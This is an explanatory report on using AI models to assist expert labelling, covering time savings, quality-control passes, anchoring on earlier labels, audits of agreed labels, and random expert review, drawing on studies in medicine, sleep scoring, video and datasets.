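In search-engine research, *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* (2024) had a better basis for comparison. It included fully manual judgements by professional assessors, judgements in which assessors edited a model's labels, and the model's labels alone. It concluded, as quoted in *LLM-based relevance assessment still can't replace human relevance assessment* (2024), that combining people and the model did not appear to bring the results closer to the fully manual ones. Without the manual judgements, the team could not have known whether the human editing was worth the effort.

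A successful check on one task does not guarantee the same result on others. Pangakis and Wolken (2025) found in *Keeping Humans in the Loop* that the quality of GPT-4's labels varied considerably between tasks, even within the same dataset. A team therefore needs a new unassisted sample when it changes its model, its guidelines or the kind of material it labels. Projects can collect this sample as they go by hiding the model's output until annotators have made a first label, as *WhoSaidIt* (2026) did.

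## Where does a model save expert time, and where does it add work?

An expert who labels alone searches for things to label, decides what each one is and enters the label. A model's suggestions can shorten all three steps, but someone then has to check them and correct the wrong ones. Whether the expert saves time depends on which of these tasks takes longest.

### What each arrangement leaves the expert to do

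Suppose a sleep scorer needs 32 minutes to score part of a night alone. The model makes 100 suggestions for the same recording, and each takes about five seconds to check. In a quality-control (QC) pass, the scorer checks only the 70 or so places where the model disagrees. These illustrative figures show where the minutes go:

| | Alone | From the start, full search | From the start, flagged places only | QC pass |
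|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searching | 20 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Deciding without the model | 8 | 2 | 0 | 8 |
| Entering labels | 4 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Checking suggestions | 0 | 8 | 8 | 6 |
| Correcting | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total minutes | 32 | 32 | 9 | 39 |

If the expert still does a full search, the suggestions save no time here, because checking and correcting them takes as long as the decisions and data entry they replace. The large saving comes from skipping the search, but the search is the expert's only protection against arousals that the model missed. Most experts probably fall between these two columns and search the unmarked places faster than they would without suggestions.

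A quality-control pass can't be faster than working alone, because it keeps the whole first pass and adds a review. It can save time only by replacing a slower check, such as a second expert rescoring the night's sleep recording. Using the model second took longer than using it from the start in the sleep and lung-scan experiments, but not among the veterinary radiologists, who spent very little time on their second step.

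Most research on labelling time does not test a QC pass. The studies described here, of side effects, tumour outlines and faces in video, compare help from the start with no help, or one kind of help with another. They can show how much time a clinic loses by waiting until the QC pass to use a model, but not how long that pass would take.

### When a draft is worth correcting

Pre-annotation gives the expert a draft to correct. The draft saves time if:

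Time to check + (share of drafts needing repair × time to repair) < time to label from blank

Rearranging this gives the largest share of drafts that can need repair before the saving disappears:

Break-even share = (time from blank − time to check) ÷ time to repair

| Illustrative task | From blank | Check | Repair | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outline a tumour | 600 seconds | 120 seconds | 300 seconds | Over 100%, so a draft always helps |
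| Label a passage of text | 60 seconds | 40 seconds | 30 seconds | 67% |
| Grade a cell | 10 seconds | 9 seconds | 5 seconds | 20% |

Drawing an outline takes much longer than checking one, so even a flawed draft from a model helps. Grading a cell takes one look and one click, and checking an existing grade takes the same look, so a draft grade saves little time.

A model can save experts time when they outline tumours for radiotherapy. In *Clinical validation of deep learning algorithms for radiotherapy targeting*, Hosny, Bitterman and colleagues (2022) asked eight radiation oncologists to outline lung tumours on scans. The oncologists took a median of 15.5 minutes when they started from scratch and 5.4 minutes when they edited a model's outline, even though they rated most of the model's outlines as needing minor changes. The finished outlines matched the reference about equally well either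 way.

The oncologists, who did not know who or what had made each outline, took 11.7 minutes to edit another expert's outline, which was not significantly faster than starting from blank. One possible reason is that the other experts' outlines came from a trial across many hospitals, while the model had learned partly from the outlines of one of the eight participants, who all worked in the same department. The comparison is weak because only four patients had an expert's outline to edit. The standard scores for overlap with the reference also did not predict how long editing took, so a team can't use them to estimate the time it will save.

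In *Are fast labeling methods reliable?*, Marzahl, Bertram and colleagues (2020) gave the same ten experts three tasks with microscope images. When the experts had to tell apart five distinctive types of cell, a model's draft labels cut the time per image from 106 seconds to 15. When they looked for rare dividing cells, the time fell from 338 seconds to 111. But when they estimated how much iron cells contained and graded them accordingly, the time barely changed (51 and 45 seconds). Marzahl and colleagues suggest that experts could check the distinctive cells at a glance, but not the grades.

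Some of the time saved on dividing cells probably came from careless checking. The researchers had built the drafts from reference labels and added deliberate errors. Experts left 71% to 84% of the false dividing cells in place, depending on how convincing the cells looked, although the same experts had marked only 14% to 26% of them when working alone. The break-even formula includes only time, so a draft that people accept without looking will always seem worthwhile.

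When a model's drafts are poor, correcting them can take nearly as long as annotating from scratch. In *Evaluating the Impact of LLM-Assisted Annotation in a Perspectivized Setting* (Belcavello, Matos and colleagues, 2025), five trained annotators labeled the situations that words in television news describe, such as buying or moving, and who or what plays each role. They accepted only 6.6% of the model's suggestions unchanged. With the drafts, the average time per sentence fell from 14.96 minutes to 12.97, but 7 of the 12 documents took at least as long. The annotators also produced about a quarter more annotations with the drafts, so the time alone understates what they gained.

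Other results fall in between. Eight people labelling opinions in short texts for *AnnoABSA* (2026) took 24 seconds per example with a model's suggestions and 35 without. In *Efficacy of a Large Language Model Data Extraction System in Evidence Reviews*, a randomised trial, people extracting data from research on infectious diseases took 27.5 minutes with a model and 34.5 without, a difference that could be due to chance. The crowdworkers studied by Schroeder and colleagues saved no time, perhaps partly because they spent extra time rating the suggestions.

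### Finding side effects in doctors' notes

The strongest recent trial comes from cancer research. Some cancer drugs make the immune system attack healthy organs, and research staff have to find these side effects in doctors' notes. In *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events* (Gallifant, Chen and colleagues, 2026), 17 staff looked for six such side effects and recorded how severe each was, whether the doctor blamed the drug and how certain the doctor was. Each person labelled ten notes by hand and ten with help from a system that splits the task among several specialised calls to a language model. The researchers randomised the order and which set of notes came with help.

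| | By hand | With help |
|---|---|---|
| Median time per note | 428 seconds | 242 seconds |
| Notes with all six current severity grades right | 19.4% | 25.9% |
| Individual severity grades right, current and past | 80% | 84% |
| Agreement on current grades, first set of notes | 0.22 | 0.85 |
| Agreement on current grades, second set of notes | 0.51 | 0.82 |

Agreement here is measured with Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, corrects for chance. The time saving was 43.5%, which is very unlikely to be due to chance. The model's help shortened several parts of the task by highlighting the relevant passages, proposing the labels and filling in the form.

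The interface may explain some of the saving. Staff working by hand used a spreadsheet, while those helped by the model used a purpose-built app with keyboard shortcuts. They rated the usability of the spreadsheet workflow at 46 out of 100 and the app at 67. A group using the same app with the model switched off would have shown how much time the model itself saved.

With the model's help, staff got every current grade right on 44 of 170 notes, compared with 33 of 170 without it, a small gain that only just reaches statistical significance (p = 0.045). The difference in individual severity grades could be due to chance, but staff with help were significantly better at judging whether the doctor had blamed the drug. Agreement among staff rose far more than accuracy, which suggests that those with help shared many of their remaining mistakes. Gallifant and colleagues think people probably anchored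 on the model's suggestions, but say their trial can't separate this from a real gain in consistency.

The saving may also be smaller in daily use. The system had an F1 of about 0.92 for detecting current side effects in the collection that supplied the trial's notes. When the researchers ran it on new notes for three months, its F1 for these was only 0.72. Staff would have more mistakes to correct at that level, and any they missed would make the labels worse. Still, 15 of the 17 participants preferred working with the system, and most sleep scorers also preferred to have help from the start.

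### Adding marks or deleting them

A model can make more suggestions, including more false ones, or fewer suggestions that are more often right. *Comparing Zealous and Restrained AI Recommendations in a Real-World Human-AI Collaboration Task* (Xu, Lien and Höllerer, 2023) compared these two approaches with 78 professional annotators, who drew boxes around faces in 30-second videos so that software could blur the faces. One group had no suggestions, one had the larger set (recall-oriented), and one had the smaller, more accurate set (precision-oriented).

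| | No suggestions | Precision-oriented | Recall-oriented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time per video | 1.05 hours | 0.91 hours | 0.73 hours |
| F1 of the suggestions alone | | 93.4% | 90.9% |
| F1 of the finished labels | 94.5% | 96.9% | 96.8% |
| Novices significantly faster than without help | | No | Yes |
| Veterans significantly faster than without help | | Yes | Yes |

The recall-oriented suggestions were less accurate overall but saved more than twice as much time. An annotator can delete a false face from the whole video with two clicks, but may have to draw and adjust a missing one across many frames. On easy videos with about one face at a time, neither kind of help saved significant time, because the annotators' ordinary tool already filled in boxes between frames.

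To see when extra suggestions save time, let q be the share of them that are correct. Each takes k seconds to check, a false one takes d seconds to delete, and adding a missing mark by hand takes A seconds. The extra suggestions save time if:

q > (k + d) ÷ (A + d)

If adding a face takes 120 seconds, checking a suggested one takes 5 and deleting one takes 3, the suggestions save time when more than about 7% are correct. A sleep scorer usually marks only the start of an arousal. If finding and marking it takes 10 seconds, checking a suggestion takes 5 and deleting one takes 1, more than 55% must be correct to save time. If the scorer searches the whole recording anyway, a correct suggestion saves only the 2 seconds or so of marking, so even perfect extra suggestions would add time. This added time may help explain why half of the sleep scorers wanted fewer suggestions from a model tuned for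 recall. The extra suggestions might still be useful because they catch arousals the scorer would miss.

The harm each error does matters as well as the expert time. One missed face can reveal someone's identity, so harm and time both favoured recall in the video task. In other tasks they may conflict.

However, the experiment does not isolate the effect of recall, because the two kinds of suggestions came from different tracking programs. The researchers had also improved the recall-oriented one after watching annotators work, for example by removing duplicate boxes and very short tracks, which annotators found tedious to fix. Some of the time saved may therefore come from these improvements.

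### Time that reappears elsewhere

When a model drafts the labels, checking them can become most of the work. In *LLMs for automatic annotation of Mandarin narrative transcripts* (2026), labelling took 24 hours with a model instead of an estimated 69 by hand, and people spent about 21 of the 24 hours checking. A faster model could save at most the other three hours or so. A more accurate model would save more time, but only if people could safely check less.

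Preparing a model's output for review also takes time. *Time efficiency, geometric accuracy, and clinical impact of AI-assisted contouring* (Søbstad, Sulen and colleagues, 2025) reports that outlining healthy organs in the head and neck took a median of 55 minutes by hand, compared with 17 minutes to check and adjust a model's outlines. Processing the scan and importing the results added about 10 minutes, which reduced the saving from 69% to 51%. A clinic that runs the model overnight would avoid most of that wait.

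In hospitals, speeding up one task may only lengthen the wait for the next. *A multi-centre real-world evaluation of AI-assisted organ at risk contouring* (Inverarity, Caswell-Midwinter and colleagues, 2026) examined the treatment plans of 626 patients in eight English radiotherapy departments. Staff typically had the organ outlines on the day of the scan when they used AI, and on day 4 when they drew them by hand. But the review of the outlines finished on day 7 either way, largely because departments booked review sessions in advance.

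The AI did change who reviewed the outlines. Senior cancer doctors reviewed all of the manual outlines but did only 38% of the first reviews of the AI's outlines, and other trained staff did the rest. A department short of doctors might value this even if patients wait just as long. The study was observational, so differences between departments may account for some of these results.

### What changes after the first few hours

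Short trials can understate the savings because people are still learning. Before their randomised trial, Gallifant and colleagues had two staff use the system for three months, and both the time per note and the difference between the two people shrank. The staff averaged 161 seconds per note, which the researchers describe as about 3.7 times as fast as working by hand, but they only estimated the manual time, at 600 seconds. In the trial, where they measured both assisted and manual times, people were about 1.8 times as fast with the system's help.

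When an expert gets faster at correcting a model's output, it is hard to tell practice from growing trust in the model. *Correction as Annotation* (Pizzorno, 2026) describes one expert who corrected a program's grammatical labels for medieval Latin inventories, with the program learning from the corrections after each round. Time per sentence fell from 2.57 minutes in the first round to 0.85 in the fifth, as the share of words needing correction fell from 54% to 14%. By the ninth round, time per sentence had fallen to 0.50 minutes, although the expert was now correcting 18% of words. The drafts were not getting easier to correct, so the expert had either become quicker at the task or started to check less carefully.

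The video study followed people for longer than most, and its results suggest that habits formed while working with a model's suggestions can persist without them. After two to three weeks, Xu and colleagues took away the suggestions and gave everyone 12 new videos. Annotators who had worked with precision-oriented suggestions were slower than the other two groups, mainly because of the novices. They also found fewer faces than those who had worked with recall-oriented suggestions. The researchers think these annotators may have got used to a lower standard, but nobody had tested the groups without help beforehand, so some of the difference may already have existed.

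Fatigue could change the results in either direction. Each person in the side-effects trial spent roughly two hours on the 20 notes, while a professional may label all day. A tired expert saves more effort by starting from a draft but is probably more likely to leave its mistakes in place. A team could check for this by planting a few known errors in the drafts, as Marzahl and colleagues did, and comparing how many of them the experts catch early and late in the day, and from one month to the next.

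## How can a quality-control pass find more errors?

A quality-control (QC) pass can correct only the mistakes that someone reviews. Reviewers usually check the items where the model and the expert disagree, so the pass works only if the model disagrees when the expert is wrong. A model that has seen the expert's labels may agree with them even when they are wrong.

### Hiding the expert's labels from the model

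In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) gave 70 doctors an hour to work through up to six written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. One group saw the model's analysis first. The other group answered first with their usual resources, such as search engines and medical references, and then pasted the case and their answers into the system. Both groups could also read a synthesis comparing the model's analysis with the doctor's.

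Doctors who saw the model's opinion first scored 85%. Those who answered first scored 75% on their own and 82% after seeing the model's opinion. The three-point difference between the groups' final scores was not statistically significant (p = 0.22). On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, however, doctors who saw the model's opinion first scored 8.9% higher (p = 0.026).

In the second-opinion group, the researchers told the model to analyse each case before considering the doctor's answers, but it doesn't seem to have done so. In 14 of 29 sampled instances (48%), the model's five diagnoses included all three of the doctor's. When the model had not seen any answers, its list included all three diagnoses that a doctor had given for the same case in only 1 of 29 instances (3%). The sample covered just two of the six cases and the researchers chose this analysis after the trial, but the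 gap is large.

If the model's list of five diagnoses repeats the doctor's three, it has room for only two new ones. This may be why the second opinion helped less with the final diagnosis, although doctors may also have made better use of the model's ideas when they saw them early. The trial can't separate these explanations, because the model had access to the doctor's answers only when it was consulted second.

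*Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) tested more directly how seeing an earlier label affects a model. GPT-4.1 sorted business messages into three categories, from compliant to prohibited. In some runs the prompt also described the task as a revision and included an earlier label, which was always wrong.

| | Earlier label hidden | Wrong earlier label shown |
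|---|---|---|
| Errors by an older classifier that GPT-4.1 corrected | 21.6% | 11.3% |
| Accuracy on messages the older classifier got right | 76.3% | 68.5% |
| The same, with a warning to ignore earlier labels | 74.4% | 74.4% |

Showing the wrong label roughly halved the number of corrections. It also led GPT-4.1 to switch to the wrong label on 17 of the 167 messages in the second row that it classified correctly without the label. Telling the model only that this was a revision did not reduce corrections, so the label itself was probably responsible.

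The warning seemed to work here but failed in a separate test, in which GPT-4.1 scored a text on a 0-to-5 scale after seeing a low earlier score. Across eight models, a low earlier score reduced the average rating by 0.01 to 0.71 points, depending on the model. All eight are older than today's leading models, so a team should test the one it plans to use. Kapetanovic and colleagues conclude that the most direct protection is to leave the earlier judgement out of the prompt.

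In a QC pass, the checking model should label the original material in a separate run, without seeing the expert's labels, notes or confidence, or any previous reviewer's verdict. Ordinary software can then compare the two sets of labels. A sleep model that reads only the recorded signals already works this way. It can't copy the expert's labels, but it can still share the expert's blind spots if it learned from similar experts' labels.

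*Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (Brunello, Curaba and colleagues, 2026) examined samples from two datasets that pair English sentences with logical formulas, and found that about 42% of the formulas in each sample were wrong. Models helped more when they judged the existing formula than when they wrote a new one and judged that instead, which seems to count against asking the model for an independent label. But the second method discarded the original formula, so it did not use disagreement between the two formulas as a sign of error. A team can get both benefits by first saving the model's independent label, then using a separate run to assess the expert's label.

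### Reviewing only the disagreements

Suppose an expert has given 1,000 items a yes-or-no label, and 100 of the labels are wrong. A model labels the same items without seeing the expert's labels and gets 80 wrong. Both are wrong on 30 items.

| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Expert right | 850 | 50 |
| Expert wrong | 70 | 30 |

They disagree on 120 items, the 70 where only the expert is wrong and the 50 where only the model is wrong. Reviewers look at these 120. If they fix 80% of the expert's 70 errors, they correct 56 and leave 14. If they also spoil 10% of the 50 labels that were right, they add 5 new errors. The 30 shared errors remain as well, because on a yes-or-no question two wrong answers are the same answer:

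Errors left = shared errors + expert's errors not fixed + correct labels spoiled = 30 + 14 + 5 = 49

The reviewers removed about half of the errors by checking 12% of the labels. A random sample of 120 labels would have contained only about 12 errors. But 30 of the remaining 49 errors never reached a reviewer, so even perfect reviewers could not have caught them.

If the expert and the model made unrelated errors, they would both be wrong on only about 8 items (10% of 80). With more than two possible labels, they could choose different wrong labels, so some of these shared errors would show up as disagreements.

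A review can also make the labels worse if the model is wrong in most of the disagreements. At the rates in this example, the reviewers correct more labels than they spoil if the expert is wrong in more than one in nine disagreements. If the expert is wrong less often than that, the team would do better to leave the labels alone or use a more accurate model.

### Auditing labels that nobody disputes

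The expert and the model agree on 880 items, and 30 of those labels (3.4%) are wrong. The team has to check a random sample of the agreed labels to estimate this error rate, because reviewing the disagreements can't reveal it.

In a sample of 200, a reviewer would expect to find about seven errors. Because of chance, that count would be consistent with anything from about 10 to 50 errors among all 880. A sample with no errors doesn't prove that the full set has none. If the true error rate were 1%, a sample of 300 would still contain no errors about one time in twenty. Smaller audits can rule out only higher error rates. If a sample of 100 contains no errors, a rate of up to about 3% is still quite possible.

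An audit of this size would directly fix only about a quarter of the shared errors, but it may be more useful for finding what they have in common. For instance, if most of the shared misses in a sleep study occur during rapid-eye-movement sleep, the clinic can have someone reread those periods in full.

Like the unassisted sample used to check agreement, the audit must include stretches that neither the expert nor the model marked. The auditor should not see either set of labels, because knowing that both were "no arousal" is a strong reason to agree.

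The auditor's mistakes matter more when labeling errors are rare. Suppose an auditor spots 80% of wrong labels but also rejects 3% of correct ones. In the example, the audit would report an error rate of 5.6% instead of 3.4%, and more than half of the reported errors would be false. A second person should therefore confirm each reported error before the team changes a label or draws conclusions about the dataset. The two reviewers who checked the logical formulas for Brunello and colleagues initially disagreed about whether the original was correct in 9.1% of cases in one dataset and 7% in the other.

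With a small dataset, a team may be able to check every item instead of a sample. *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (2026), for example, describes how researchers used language models to propose tags for 257 papers and then checked every paper by hand, including those where the proposed tags had matched. They also looked for relevant tags missing from the proposals.

### Relabelling with the model's answers hidden

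*WhoSaidIt* describes how the language-learning company Duolingo combined several of these safeguards when it revised labels for short texts in 11 languages. The labels recorded what each text implies about its speaker, such as whether the speaker is an adult, a parent or a vegetarian.

The team first made the labelling guidelines more detailed and had a model use them to label texts that people had already labelled. The team then selected about twice as many texts where the model's label differed from the old one as texts where the two matched. One trained annotator per language relabelled the selected texts without seeing the model's labels. A senior expert audited a random sample of the new labels and reviewed some of those that still differed from the model's. If a case was still unclear, the team kept the annotator's label.

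Measured against the new labels, the old ones had a precision above 0.9 for eight of the nine attributes, but their recall was often only around 0.5. So the original annotators had rarely applied a label wrongly but had often missed one that applied. Their recall was probably higher across the whole collection, because the team had selected texts on which the model disagreed with them.

The 1,000-item example shows how large this effect can be. The expert is wrong in 70 of the 120 disagreements (58%) but in only 3.4% of the agreed labels. A sample with two disagreements for every agreed label would contain about 40% errors, although only 10% of all the labels are wrong. To estimate the overall rate, the team has to weight each group by its true size:

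Overall error rate = 0.12 × 58.3% + 0.88 × 3.4% = 10%

Some old labels also became "wrong" only because the guidelines changed. For example, annotators no longer inferred a speaker's gender from their partner's gender, and the old and new English labels for male speakers agreed barely better than chance (a kappa of 0.03). When many disagreements have the same cause, a team should check whether the rule is clear before asking reviewers to settle them one at a time.

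The project had no comparison group in which annotators saw the model's answers, so it didn't measure how much hiding them helped. But it shows that a company can use this arrangement on real data with only one main annotator per language.

### Random expert review of cell labels

A team can also use random review to control how much work it leaves to a model. In *Conformal Annotation with Randomized Expert Review* (Zhang, Huang and Jin, 2026), a model labels cells in tissue images and experts check only some of the labels. In the usual QC pass, the model checks the expert instead, but the method is still useful there because it keeps working as the material changes, for example when a pathologist moves from one part of a slide to another.

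The method starts with a small set of cells that experts have labelled, a model that scores each cell for every possible type, and two choices by the team: the error rate it will tolerate and the share of cells that experts will audit. In the main experiments, both were 10%. The cells arrive in batches of about 500, and each batch goes through four steps:

1. For each cell, the software lists every type whose score is above a threshold for that type.
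2. It picks 10% of the batch at random, and an expert labels those cells.
3. Among the rest, a cell with at most one type on its list gets an automatic label. If the list is empty, the software uses the highest-scoring type. Cells with longer lists wait for an expert.
4. The software uses the expert's labels to adjust the thresholds for the next batch.

The adjustment works separately for each cell type. The threshold for T cells, for example, starts at the score that 10% of recently audited T cells fall below. The software then updates this percentage, called the level:

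New level = old level + step size × (target rate × audited T cells − audited T cells missing from their lists)

Suppose the audit includes 10 T cells, and "T cell" is missing from 3 of their lists instead of the expected 1. With a step size of 0.01, the level falls from 0.10 to 0.10 + 0.01 × (1 − 3) = 0.08. This lowers the threshold, so "T cell" stays on more lists and fewer cells get an automatic label. If "T cell" had been missing from fewer of these lists than expected, the threshold would have risen.

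Zhang and colleagues prove that, in the long run, the share of lists that omit the true type settles at the target. This holds for each cell type and for cells that no expert audited. An automatic label can be wrong only when the list omits the true type, so in the long run at most 10% of unaudited cells get a wrong automatic label. The proof relies mainly on the audit being random, so auditing only suspicious cells would not give the same guarantee. It doesn't require new cells to resemble earlier ones.

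The researchers tested the method on more than 315,000 cells from pancreas, lung and ovary tissue. The error rate generally moved towards the target or stayed below it, although it moved more slowly for rare cell types. Up to 70% of cells in the lung sample needed no expert. In the pancreas sample, the software labelled almost none of the rare endocrine cells automatically, because the model's scores for them were unreliable. When the researchers set the thresholds only once, the final error rate varied much more from run to run.

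The 10% limit applies to all unaudited cells, not just those with automatic labels, so the error rate among the automatic labels can exceed 10%. When experts audit 100 of 1,000 cells, the guarantee allows up to 90 wrong automatic labels among the other 900. That is up to 13% of the automatic labels if 700 cells have them, and up to 45% if only 200 do. A team that plans to train a model on the automatic labels should therefore measure their error rate separately.

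The guarantee also assumes that the expert's audit labels are right. In the method's demonstration interface, the expert sees the model's top choice for each audited cell and corrects it if necessary. If the expert missed some of the model's mistakes, the model would look more accurate than it is, and the software would then label too many cells automatically. The main experiments could not reveal this problem because they used existing reference labels instead of an expert's answers. Hiding the model's choice during the audit would avoid the problem.

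### How many flagged labels are really wrong?

Label-error detection software searches a finished dataset for labels that may be wrong, often by flagging those to which a model assigns a low probability. *Learning to Detect Label Errors by Making Them* (2025) describes another approach, in which researchers deliberately corrupt some labels and train a detector to recognise them.

*Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026) describes a test on difficult images from ImageNet, a well-known collection of labelled photographs. When GPT-4o disagreed with trained annotators, the annotators admitted a mistake or added the model's answer to their own in about half of the cases. They were judging their own work, so the model may have been right more often than that. The share would probably be different on ordinary images or with a newer model.

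The share of flags that are real depends heavily on how many labels are wrong to begin with. On one of the logic datasets, the model that Brunello and colleagues favoured rejected only about 3% of the correct formulas. Suppose a detector has the same false-alarm rate and catches 80% of wrong labels. In a dataset of 1,000 labels, it would produce:

| Wrong labels in the dataset | Real errors flagged | False flags | Share of flags that are real |
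|---|---|---|---|
| 425 | 340 | 17 | 95% |
| 100 | 80 | 27 | 75% |
| 20 | 16 | 29 | 35% |

A detector that works well on a messy dataset can waste a lot of expert time on a clean one. Making it stricter reduces false flags but misses more errors. In *A Human-in-the-Loop Label Error Detection Framework Applied to Arabic-Script HTR Datasets* (2026), the strictest settings found fewer than 30% of the errors in one collection of handwriting. The false flags were mostly correct labels for writing that was hard to read. If reviewers change too many of these correct labels, they remove the difficult examples that a model could learn most from.

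Letting the model fix labels by itself is faster but riskier. In a simulation by Brunello and colleagues, 90% of the labels in one logic dataset were correct after a reviewer had checked 5% of them. About 42% had been wrong at the start, so the reviewer's fixes alone could have raised accuracy to only about 63%. The model's own rewriting must have added at least 27 percentage points. On a third dataset, where all the formulas were already correct, automatic rewriting introduced errors into up to 5% of them.

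### Prompting deletions as well as additions

The sleep scorers and veterinary radiologists both left many probably false marks in place, and neither group had highlights showing which of their marks the model didn't support. A QC pass can list the unsupported marks for the expert to keep or delete one by one.

This can be a very efficient use of time. In the earlier worked case with 1,000 real arousals and the stronger model, the expert made 700 correct and 300 false marks. Comparing them with the model's suggestions gives two lists to review:

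| | Places to review | Change would be right | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the model marked it: add? | 740 | 240 | 32% |
| Only the expert marked it: delete? | 240 | 200 | 83% |

The deletion list is a third as long, and most of the marks on it are false. In the earlier case, a QC pass that only added marks ended with 844 correct and 400 false, an F1 of 0.75. Suppose the expert also goes through the deletion list and removes 60% of its false marks and 10% of its correct ones. That leaves 840 correct and 280 false marks, which raises F1 to 0.79 and loses only 4 real arousals.

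Deletion prompts need a model with high recall. With the weaker model from the same case, the list would contain 150 correct marks as well as the 200 false ones, so 43% of the suggested deletions would be wrong. Measured recall also depends on the choice of reference labels. In Kraft and colleagues' experiment, the model missed only 3 of the 76 consensus arousals in the QC recordings, so deleting every mark it didn't support would have removed at most 3 correct marks from each scorer's work. Judged by the clinic's labels, the model missed about 30 arousals, so the same rule could have removed up to 30 correct marks.

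Some datasets need missing annotations added. *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (2025) describes a dataset of factual errors whose original annotators had often left errors out. The researchers had a model propose as many missing errors as it could, and people reviewed the proposals. The finished dataset has 1,405 examples. The researchers excluded another 181 because the reviewers couldn't tell whether the suggested error was real. Excluding unclear examples is a useful third option besides adding or rejecting a suggested error.

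A team can use a small random audit to decide where to start. Reviewers should begin with possible additions if the experts mostly miss things, as the original annotators did at Duolingo, and with possible deletions if the experts mark too much.

### Who should review the disagreements?

The expert who made the labels knows the material and may remember why they made a difficult choice, but they also have a reason to defend it. They can still make useful changes. When the doctors in Everett and colleagues' trial revised their answers after the second opinion, their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. Some of the improvement may have come from thinking about the case again.

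A different expert has no earlier answer to defend but needs time to learn the material. For arousals this may not take long, because the reviewer can judge a short clip without reading the whole night's recording. The clip must include at least ten seconds before the arousal, because the rules require that much sleep beforehand. Starting afresh takes much longer for a diagnosis that depends on a patient's full history.

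Reviewers should not know which answer came from the model. In *Towards Consistent Detection of Cognitive Distortions* (2025), experts saw a model's label and a reference label in random order, without knowing which was which. They could choose either, both or neither, or accept part of one. A clinic could do the same by showing reviewers a stretch of recording and asking whether it contains an arousal, without saying who marked it. Reviewers would then answer the same question whether the model had suggested adding or deleting a mark, so they would have no existing mark to defend. The drawback is that they would not see the model's explanations, although the sleep experiment did not show how much those help in a QC pass.

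A tie-breaking rule such as Duolingo's, which keeps the annotator's label in unclear cases, protects correct labels but also preserves some errors. In the 1,000-item example, suppose the rule lowers the share of correct labels that reviewers wrongly change from 10% to 4%, and the share of errors they fix from 80% to 70%. It would then protect 3 more correct labels but leave 7 more errors. At these rates, the rule would reduce total errors only if the model were wrong in more than about 63% of the disagreements, compared with 42% here.

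Sometimes the disagreements reveal a problem with one annotator's work rather than isolated wrong labels. For *Auto-Features* (2026), a collection of labelled car adverts, a model relabelled 5,440 records so the team could compare its labels with those from 44 annotator accounts. Two accounts agreed with the model far less than people agreed with each other, and a manual check confirmed that the users of both had misunderstood the task. The manual check was essential because the team had only 6 records from one account and 24 from the other.

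The team then replaced those 30 records with the model's own labels and reported that agreement between people and the model had risen slightly. Some of that rise came from comparing the model with itself. Having another person relabel the 30 records would have avoided this problem with little extra work.
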